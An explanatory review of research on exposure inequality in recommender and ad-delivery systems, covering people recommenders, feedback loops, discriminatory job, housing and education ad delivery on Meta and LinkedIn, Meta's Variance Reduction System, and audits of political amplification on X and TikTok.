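In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 rounds of "who to follow" suggestions on networks based on Tuenti, a Spanish social network. A sufficiently homophilic minority gained disproportionate exposure under every recommender, while a minority that mostly followed the majority lost exposure.

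The studies disagree because they make different assumptions about the majority. In Karimi and colleagues' main results, both groups have the same homophily, but in most of Fabbri and colleagues' modified networks, the majority has no preference. If a minority of 30% directs 70% of its follows to its own members, and the majority follows people regardless of group, the minority gets 42% of all follows (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). If the minority directs only 5% of its follows to its own members, it gets 22.5%. *Link recommendations* (2022) supports this explanation. Minorities in that study were over-represented among the most prominent accounts mainly when the majority preferred to link outside its own group, or when the minority was more homophilic than the majority.

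A minority may gain exposure as a group even if most of its members do not, and measuring exposure by group would not show this. In Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, some recommenders directed most suggestions to a few "super-star" accounts in both the minority and the majority.

### Do loops make users more alike or drive groups apart?

Feedback loops can make users' reading more similar on average while driving groups of users apart. Suppose 100 users belong to two groups of 50, and any two users share 20% of what they read. After a year of personalised recommendations, members of the same group share 80% and members of different groups share nothing. The average overlap across all pairs has doubled to about 40%. A researcher who measured only this average would conclude that users had become more alike and would miss the split between the groups.

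Studies need to compare users within and between groups. Chaney and colleagues compared each simulated user with their nearest neighbour and with random users, and found that repeated training made users more similar in both comparisons. Mansoury and colleagues found that men's and women's profiles converged. But neither simulation gave users a reason to avoid the other group's content, as partisans might have, so the results may not apply to politics.

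The type of product also matters. In Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon simulation, as adoption rose from zero to full, the average overlap between users more than doubled under three recommenders. On Last.fm, which has many more items per user, it rose by 15% at most. The most popular tracks there gained almost no new listeners, but the same people played them more.

Researchers also disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Some earlier studies found that recommendations broadened what each person consumed while narrowing what people consumed collectively. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared high and low adoption rates at the end of their simulation. But when they followed users over time, each person's consumption became less diverse under every recommender. They conclude that the broadening is illusory.

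That conclusion is too strong. The decline occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed any recommendations. The simulated users drew 40% of their independent options from their own most frequent past choices, which would narrow their consumption even without a recommender. The measure may also rise as a history gets longer, because a user counts as perfectly diverse until she buys the same item twice. The simulation therefore shows that a person's consumption can become less diverse over time and still be more diverse than it would have been without recommendations.

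Field studies haven't settled how recommendations affect the variety of what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues review some in which recommendations reduced the variety of music people listened to, and others in which individuals explored more while total demand became more concentrated. Many of these studies cover only a short period, which may be long enough for a model to retrain but not for users' tastes to change.

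### Does ranking change what sources produce?

Most experiments with feeds test whether ranking changes the people who see them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that these experiments miss a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread, which gradually changes the content available to everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment".

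This process can occur even if readers' habits stay the same. Suppose 20% of the headlines from a group of publishers are angry, angry headlines get 40% more views than others, and each month the publishers match each kind's share of headlines to its share of the previous month's views. Angry headlines rise to 26% of the total after one month, 57% after five and 88% after ten.

This could explain why experiments on beliefs have had mixed results even if ranking does serious damage over time. Clementson contrasts a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months, with a later one on X, where the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions. In another experiment, reported in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users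 over three months and found no measurable effect on beliefs about false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation.

Such small experiments can't rule out an effect on supply. If an experiment covers 1% of a publisher's audience and cuts the publisher's exposure to that group by 70%, the publisher loses only 0.7% of its views. A null result from such an experiment is compatible with the supply argument but doesn't support it. The experiments Clementson contrasts measured effects on viewers, so they provide no direct evidence that ranking changed what anyone produced.

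Other work gives the argument some indirect support. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop between users' behaviour and ranking, and find that giving more weight to likes and shares amplifies misinformation. This supports the claim that ranking can reward bad content, but not the claim that sources respond to that reward. Munger argues in a blog post that the effect of audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. But he is sceptical about the power of algorithms, and audience feedback can teach producers what works without any ranking.

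*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* compared seven platforms and found that when the same user posted both higher-quality and lower-quality news, the lower-quality posts got more engagement on average. This was true on every platform, including where no algorithm ranked the posts, which is the best evidence against blaming ranking. Sources would therefore have a reason to produce worse news even if every feed were chronological. Higher-quality news was still much more common and got far more engagement in total, so this incentive had not made lower-quality news dominant. Publishers may care about their reputations, subscribers or professional standards as well as clicks.

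Ranking could still strengthen the incentive by turning a small advantage in engagement into a large one in views. A platform could test this by changing how strongly its ranking rewards engagement for a random subset of sources, then comparing what those sources and the others publish over the next year.

If the supply argument is right, a chronological baseline can hide this effect, just as it can hide an algorithm's past influence on whom people follow. For example, if ranking has led sources to increase angry posts from 20% to 30% of their output, and the ranked and chronological feeds both now show 30%, measured amplification is 0%.

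## Who is shown job, housing and education offers

An advertising auction can create an exposure gap without a feedback loop, even if nobody intends it. Each time Facebook can show someone an advert, it runs an auction among all the advertisers trying to reach that person. An employer competes with shops, banks and games companies as well as other employers. If those rivals bid more to reach women than to reach men, an employer that bids the same for everyone will reach fewer women.

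Suppose an employer makes the same bid for 100 slots on women's screens and 100 on men's. Retailers outbid it for 60 of the women's slots and 20 of the men's. The employer's advert therefore appears in 40 of the women's slots and 80 of the men's, so women see a third of its impressions (showings of the advert). The employer did not ask for this difference, and the retailers were bidding only to sell their products.

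The platform's own predictions are a second possible cause, because the highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to pick the winner:

total value = bid × predicted chance of the desired action + quality score

The desired action is often a click. Suppose the employer bids $1 per click and quality scores are zero. In five typical women's slots, the strongest rivals have total values of 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 cents. In five men's slots, they have 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 cents. The platform predicts that 2% of men will click, which gives the employer a total value of 2 cents and four of the five men's slots. Its success with women depends on the prediction for them:

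| Predicted chance that a woman clicks | Employer's total value | Women's slots won | Men's slots won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 2 cents | 40% | 80% |
| 2.6% | 2.6 cents | 60% | 80% |

The middle row is the original example, where price alone causes the gap. A lower prediction for women widens the gap, and a higher one partly offsets the price difference. Researchers outside the platform see only the final audience, so they need carefully designed studies to separate the effect of price from the effect of the predictions.

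### Price or prediction?

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker tested a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. The advertiser targeted all adults and set the same maximum bid per click for both sexes, initially 20 cents. Men got 28% more impressions than women (about 2.53 million compared with 1.98 million), and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44.

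Women's behaviour didn't seem to explain the gap. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131% of impressions), and other data suggested that women were more active on Facebook. The gap also had no significant relationship with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and legal equality in each country.

Price is a better explanation. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more on average to reach women, with a larger premium for those aged 25 to 44. This may be because women are more valuable to advertisers. At a separate retailer, women who clicked on adverts were more likely than men to go on towards a purchase. The careers advertiser paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, which is compatible with higher prices for women because it had set the same maximum bid for both. It could have lost the expensive auctions for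 women and paid ordinary prices in the ones it won.

The test suggests that the auction plays a role but doesn't fully separate its effect from other causes, because the researchers did not vary the competition among advertisers. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on other advertisers' bids suggestive rather than conclusive. The click rates also cover only the people Facebook chose to show the advert to. If Facebook picked only the women most likely to click, they could click more than the men even if women in general were less interested.

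Smaller tests in the United States found gaps in the same direction on other platforms. Men got 59% of impressions on Google's display network (among people whose sex Google reported), 56% on Twitter and 86% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where the tests found that men clicked more than women, so price and prediction may both have contributed to the gap there.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports separate Facebook experiments for the two causes. To isolate competition, the researchers ran the same advert to the same kind of audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. This matches the price explanation, because a larger budget can win more of the expensive slots.

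To isolate how the platform handles content, the researchers ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all faced the same competition. Eleven kinds of job advert reached very different audiences. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing adverts ranged from about 51% to 72% Black.

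Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's viewers, so the researchers had to infer it. They used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to target white voters in one set of regions and Black voters in another. They could then estimate who had seen each advert from Facebook's report of where it appeared. For housing, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in different places wanted different homes.

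Another experiment tested whether Facebook was merely responding to early clicks. The researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the male pictures and about 45% men for the female ones. Viewers couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images itself and using the result to choose the audience.

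### Jobs with the same qualifications

US employment law allows preferences based on qualifications that a job really requires, so Facebook could defend showing lumber job ads to more men than women by arguing that more men are qualified. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements in companies or industries that employ different proportions of women.

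| Job | More men in the workforce | More women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, a car dealer | Reeds Jewelers |

The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time to the same audience, which had about equal numbers of men and women. If only qualifications affected who saw the adverts, women should have made up the same share of viewers for both. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

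On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. For example, women were a larger share of the audience for Instacart than for Domino's, and for Netflix than for Nvidia. On LinkedIn, only one of nine comparisons narrowly reached significance. This is very weak evidence of a gap, because nine independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time even if there were no real gap.

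The LinkedIn tests could also have missed modest gaps. LinkedIn reported no breakdown by sex, so the researchers inferred viewers' sex from their counties, and LinkedIn hid the county for 31–43% of impressions in the runs they checked. In one run, women were 52% of identifiable viewers for the car dealer and 46% for the jeweller, a difference that was not statistically significant. LinkedIn clearly did better than Facebook in this audit, but the audit can't show that LinkedIn treated men and women equally.

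This design isolates the platform's prediction and rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out differences in preferences. Women may be more interested in delivering groceries than pizzas, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. For any job recommender, people dispute whether differences in taste justify differences in the opportunities shown. Imana and colleagues argue that they may not be a justification under US law.

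The size of the gaps also depended on the advertiser's chosen goal. In the main tests, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advert, as most employers probably would. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in at least two of three runs for each job. Employers can therefore reduce the gaps by changing this setting, but can't remove them.

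### College adverts and job recommendations

Seeing more education adverts can be a disadvantage. Some for-profit colleges in the United States leave graduates financially worse off, and critics have accused such colleges of targeting racial minorities. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired for-profit colleges with public ones to test ad delivery on Meta's platform. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. Both admit nearly everyone who applies and offer part-time online degrees. The target audience was half Black and half white.

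With neutral pictures and text, Meta showed the for-profit college's advert to relatively more Black users than the public college's advert. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs of colleges, and it was larger with the kind of adverts that the colleges themselves run. Adverts for three other schools whose enrolment or marketing had drawn legal scrutiny also went to relatively more Black users.

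Like the job pairs, this design holds competition constant and isolates the platform's choices. Users' familiarity with a college or family ties to it could still affect the predictions, though the researchers tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in other states. Counting education adverts alone would miss the problem, because Black and white users could see the same number while Black users saw more for colleges with poor results.

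A job site's ordinary recommendations normally don't compete with shops' adverts, so the prices shops pay for adverts can't explain a gap there. The pay gap Rus and colleagues found in job recommendations, for example, came from the software's predictions. An earlier audit by Datta and colleagues (2015), which Imana and colleagues describe, found that female Google accounts were shown fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Its method couldn't separate the effects of Google's algorithm from those of competition or other users' activity, so it couldn't identify the cause of the gap.

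### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

In 2022, Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations that its housing advertising was discriminatory. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which it introduced for housing adverts in 2023 and later extended voluntarily to jobs and credit.

The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertising impressions that the advert's target audience received on Meta in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for this particular advert. The settlement then defines

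variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, not statistical variance. In the employer's example, men and women have equal numbers of slots, so each group's eligible ratio is 50%. Women get 33% of the employer's impressions and men get 67%, so the variance is 17%.

Meta's system repeatedly measures variance while an advert runs and adjusts the bids Meta places for the advertiser, raising them for some users and lowering them for others. Total value is the bid times the prediction, so a higher bid can make up for expensive slots or a low prediction. To measure variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive individual users' sex or race.

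The settlement requires variance by sex to be below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and variance by estimated race to be below that level for 81.0% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months, but it works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no adverts of its own.

Imana and colleagues identify weaknesses in these terms. The targets count impressions rather than people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. The targets also count every advert equally, which would let Meta leave out the largest ones. Using political adverts as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that exempting the biggest 19% of adverts would exempt 79% of impressions. They did not find that Meta does this.

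The third weakness is that Meta can meet the targets by taking exposure away from the group that has more. The employer in the example could reduce its variance to 10% either by raising women's slots from 40 to about 53 or by cutting men's slots from 80 to 60, but the cut would not show the ad to any more women.

### What the system changed

In the first independent tests of the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts with and without it. They used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and finance, and switched the system on by declaring an advert to be about housing. Each advert ran for a day with a budget of $20.

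Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average audience of adverts that ran with the system on. That estimate depends on the system working, which makes the results weaker than they look. The race results still show that the system moved audiences consistently towards a common mix.

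The system's effects on reach and price don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair advert, which would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black women, the system made the audience more balanced partly by showing the advert to fewer people in both of the groups being compared.

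The system seemed to have much less effect on job and credit adverts, to which Meta extended it voluntarily, than on housing adverts. The hair advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the researchers declared it as a housing advert, and 55–60% Black when they declared it as a job or credit advert. In the job and credit tests, variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing, though Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets in these categories. The test used one advert and three audiences, so it may not represent real job adverts.

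The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally between four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, but the result suggests that balance can cost less than it did under Meta's system.

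Most employers couldn't split an advert's budget between groups themselves, because rules against discrimination stop them from targeting by sex or race. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run their careers advert in separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected it. Meta would have to split the budget for the advertiser, as it already does for other purposes.

### Why equal bids can widen the gap

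Requiring employers to bid equally for everyone can worsen the imbalance it is meant to correct. Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay show this in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* (*Marketing Science*) with a model in which two advertisers compete, an employer that values all users equally and a retailer that values one group more. Each decides how much to spend on each group and gets a share of that group's ad slots equal to its share of the spending.

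Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men. Reaching anyone is worth 3 to the employer, while reaching a woman is worth 4 to the retailer and reaching a man is worth 1. Solving the model gives these results:

| Rule | Employer's spending per woman and per man | Employer's share of women's slots | Employer's share of men's slots | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.73 and 0.56 | 43% | 75% | 2.46 |
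| Equal spending | 0.61 and 0.61 | 39% | 78% | 2.35 |
| Equal spending with a top-up | 0.74 and 0.74 | 55% | 55% | 2.73 |

With no restriction, the employer already spends more on women, because competition for them is stronger. An equal-spending rule makes it move money from women to men, which widens the gap from 32 to 39 percentage points. But if reaching someone were worth only 1.5 to the employer, it would spend less on women without the rule, and the rule would narrow the gap from 33 points to 29. The rule switches from narrowing the gap to widening it when the employer's value passes the geometric mean of the retailer's two values, which is √(4 × 1) = 2 here.

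Under the top-up rule, the platform also promises to increase the employer's effective budget for women by as much as needed to equalise exposure. In the model's solution, the platform never has to pay, because the retailer knows that spending more per woman than per man would trigger the top-up. The retailer therefore spreads its money evenly and competes harder for men. Total spending rises, and the platform earns 11% more than with no restriction.

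In the model, the top-up rule does not benefit everyone, contrary to the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026). Men see fewer of the employer's adverts than they would with no restriction, and the total seen by men and women also falls. In this example, the total falls by about 7% and the employer's profit falls by a fifth. Giving women equal access may justify these losses.

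The top-up also differs from Meta's current system in who bears the cost. Meta changes bids within the advertiser's own budget, so an employer reaches a more balanced audience but fewer people. Under the top-up rule, the platform would have to add its own money if the retailer didn't back down. The model, however, covers only gaps caused by the price of attention. If the gap comes from low click predictions, a top-up could still equalise exposure, but the platform might have to pay for it.

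## Political groups on X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube

When one party's ordinary posts reach more people than another's, the likely causes are the ranking, the accounts people follow, and how many posts each side produces. Ad prices can't explain the gap because these posts don't compete in an advertising auction. Most studies of X find that its algorithmic feed contains more right-wing content than its chronological feed. The evidence for TikTok points the same way but is weaker, and the results of YouTube audits conflict on the direction.

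### Twitter before Elon Musk

In 2020, two years before Musk bought Twitter, its algorithmic feed helped right-wing parties more than left-wing ones. Huszár and colleagues tracked posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August of that year. They compared the posts' reach among users with the algorithmic feed to their reach among a random 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified every major party, but in every country except Germany it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than the largest one on the left.

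The difference between parties was greatest in Canada, where the share of users reached was 167% higher than in the chronological feed for the Conservatives and 43% higher for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it was 176% higher for the Conservatives and 112% higher for Labour. The British Conservatives therefore reached 2.76 times their chronological share and Labour 2.12 times, which gave the Conservatives a relative advantage of 30%. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada's Conservatives were in opposition.

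However, individual politicians on the right had no significant advantage over those on the left. Amplification varied within parties, from below zero to 400%. The party and individual results can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. The experiment therefore shows that right-wing parties gained more reach, but not that the algorithm promoted a post because its author was conservative.

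Far-left and far-right parties, such as Spain's Vox and Germany's Die Linke and AfD, generally gained less from the feed than moderate parties in the same country.

The result for American news depended on who rated the outlets' bias. Huszár and colleagues examined about 100 million posts that linked to news articles. Under AllSides' ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the partisan left gained only 10.5%, less than most other groups. The two sets of ratings largely agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to place left-wing outlets nearer the centre than AllSides does.

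### What X's feed contained in 2023

The best evidence about X under Musk comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with American users in the summer of 2023. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

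| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +17% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +22% |

Whether this is a right-wing skew depends on the baseline. Compared with the chronological feed, it is, because conservative posts gained much more than liberal ones. The difference is slightly larger when the two feeds are compared for the same person, with conservative posts gaining 19.9%. But people using the algorithmic feed still saw nearly two liberal posts for every conservative one.

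The liberal majority probably reflects the participants, 46% of whom were Democrats and 21% Republicans. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in the feeds of Republicans and Independents, whom the researchers combined. By the mixture standard, this slightly improved Democrats' feeds and slightly worsened the others'.

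News outlets' share of posts changed much more than the partisan balance did. Liberal news outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7% of posts and conservative ones from 3.2% to 1.3%, so both lost more than half their share. Activists gained on both sides, and the algorithm promoted those on the user's own side more strongly. A study that measured only the balance between left and right would miss this shift from news outlets to activists.

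### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feeds changed people's views. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 had used the chronological one.

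The design therefore contains two experiments, one on people switched to the algorithmic feed and one on people switched off it. The table shows the changes in percentage points, relative to similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
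| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off had an effect of only 0.02. The second experiment had three times as many people, so it should have detected a reversal of the same size.

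Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. A few weeks of posts may be enough to change someone's opinion of a news story but not their party affiliation.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people keeping the accounts they find through the algorithm. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, an increase of 9.0 percentage points. If long-term users of the algorithm had already followed such accounts, turning it off would leave much of its influence in place.

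This is plausible, and it fits an earlier experiment on Twitter. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) reports that the first accounts a bot followed strongly affected the politics of what it later saw. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning ones drifted towards the centre.

But the evidence that the accounts people followed explain the change in their views is weaker than the evidence that their views changed. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and the analysis of their later feeds used an even smaller sample and had a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. The researchers also didn't switch these people back to the chronological feed to see whether their new opinions lasted. They inferred persistence from other people,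 who had used the algorithm before the study began.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusually easy or hard to influence. They were slightly older and more educated than the other users, and more often used X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but it couldn't account for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

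A larger change in exposure also did not predict a larger shift in opinion. The conservative share rose more for Democrats, but Republicans and Independents appeared to account for the shift. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people already sympathetic to conservative messages are easier to persuade, though their sample was too small to test this reliably.

### X after the 2024 election

Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 accounts run by AI agents and found a similar degree of right-wing amplification in November 2024. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feeds, and the algorithmic feeds amplified them by 23.3%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feeds, and their change of −6.1% in the algorithmic feeds was not statistically significant.

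These agents saw about three right-leaning posts for every left-leaning one in their algorithmic feeds, whereas Gauthier's participants saw about two liberal posts for every conservative one. The two studies used different labels and kinds of accounts, so the gap doesn't mean that X moved sharply to the right in 16 months. Their results are much closer on amplification than on the overall balance.

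The agents' political personas make it possible to compare users on the two sides:

| Amplification of | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Posts by authors with many followers | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Left-leaning accounts saw more posts from the other side, while right-leaning accounts saw more from their own side and fewer from the other. Morosini and colleagues call this an asymmetric echo chamber. If the algorithm only gave people more of what they already liked, left-leaning accounts should also have seen more posts from their own side.

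The cut in left-leaning posts was modest in absolute terms. They made up 6.5% of posts overall, so a 17% cut would remove about 11 posts in every 1,000. Right-leaning posts rose by roughly 35 per 1,000 across all accounts, about three times as much.

A plausible cause is that the algorithmic feed includes posts by strangers. If the most popular political posts on X leaned right in the weeks after Trump's victory, a ranker that gathered popular posts from the whole platform would show more of them to everyone, even without a rule favouring the right. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), an earlier study that looked only at accounts people already followed, supports part of this explanation. It found that the algorithm amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% for their far-left followers. The algorithm may also have reduced the visibility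 of right-leaning accounts for the same people, but that result was uncertain. Twitter could therefore have promoted both like-minded accounts that a user followed and right-leaning strangers.

The toxic posts are harder to explain. Epstein and colleagues suggested that Democrats see more posts they dislike because they reply angrily, but these agents couldn't write replies. The agents could still open other people's replies, and X's model may also have learned from real users who resembled them.

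Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm in early 2023 favoured strongly partisan posts for users on both sides, increasing posts' distance from the political centre by 0.24 standard deviations. An algorithm can therefore give both sides more partisan content and still give one side an extra advantage.

### Germany's 2025 election

In the weeks before Germany's federal election, X's algorithmic feed showed far more posts from the far-right AfD than from any other party. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) created two sock puppet accounts that followed 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January, they saved the first 35 posts in each feed every half hour. They then compared each party's share of the politicians' posts that appeared in the feeds with its share of the posts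 the politicians wrote.

| Party | Share of posts written | Share of posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% |

The pattern favoured populists on both the left and the right. The left-wing BSW got about seven and a half times its share of posts, while the centre-right CDU got less than its share. The 2020 result was the opposite, with Twitter amplifying extreme parties less than moderate ones. However, the earlier study used a chronological baseline and this one used all politicians' posts, so the difference between their results may not be due only to changes in the algorithm.

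The baseline also exaggerates the figure for the BSW. The sock puppets followed seven of its 13 accounts in the study, but only eight or nine of the roughly 70 to 90 accounts from each of the AfD, SPD, CDU and Greens. Because following an account made its posts more likely to appear, some of the BSW's advantage came from the study design. This can't explain the gap between the AfD and the SPD, since the sock puppets followed about one in eight politicians from both.

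Engagement better explains part of that gap. Posts by AfD members got more likes and reposts than posts by members of other parties, and about twice as many in January as a month or two earlier. Musk had begun to promote the AfD on 20 December, and his account appeared in the feeds more often than any other. A platform's owner can therefore affect its ranking by posting as well as by changing its code.

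To separate the effects of engagement and party, the researchers ran a regression on 46,697 posts. With the same number of likes, views and other reactions, an AfD post still appeared 1.09 more times per account over the month than the regression predicted. But the whole model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, or 6% without party. The model also didn't include the text or pictures of posts, which could differ between parties, so it can't establish that X ranked posts by party. The sock puppets had nearly identical feeds, so the audit describes only users who follow politicians of every party.

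### Republican and Democratic accounts on TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so people can't shape it much by choosing whom to follow. Researchers also have no chronological TikTok feed to use as a baseline, so Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead compared accounts that they trained in mirror-image ways (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*).

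Each week from April to November 2024, researchers created 21 TikTok accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account spent one day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended, except for a few accounts in Georgia that skipped the first day's viewing. Of 567 attempts, 323 succeeded, and these accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos that had English transcripts, which were about a quarter of the total.

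Republican accounts got about 11.5 percentage points more co-partisan content than Democratic accounts, which got about 7.5 points more cross-partisan content. Most of the cross-partisan gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. Videos praising the other side were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

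The Democratic accounts saw more content from the other side, so they might look better served under the mixture standard. But a feed can raise its cross-partisan share without presenting the other side's case, because an attack on Democrats may do little to explain why someone would vote Republican.

The first alternative explanation is that Republican videos were more popular. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by asking what TikTok would have shown if it had picked videos in proportion to their engagement. Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of Democratic and Republican videos, and each Democratic video has 2,000 likes while each Republican video has 3,000. Sampling by likes would give 40% Democratic and 60% Republican videos, a gap of 0.2.

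The actual gap across the paired accounts was also about 0.2. The researchers built 48 models of this kind from counts such as likes, comments, plays and followers, some of which gave more weight to newer videos. Every model predicted a smaller Republican lead than the researchers observed, and most predicted a Democratic lead. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that even the most favourable combination of public counts explained only 5.7% of the gap.

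This makes popularity an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out ranking by predicted engagement. TikTok has data that outsiders can't see, such as how long each kind of viewer watches. People who watch Democratic politicians could still spend a long time on a Republican video that gets an ordinary number of likes. The researchers looked for such cross-party interest in the comments and found no sign that Republican videos attracted unusually many Democrats, but most people who watch a video don't comment.

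The supply of partisan videos is a more serious problem. The researchers matched the training channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, acknowledges that some of this imbalance in the experiment came from the platform itself.

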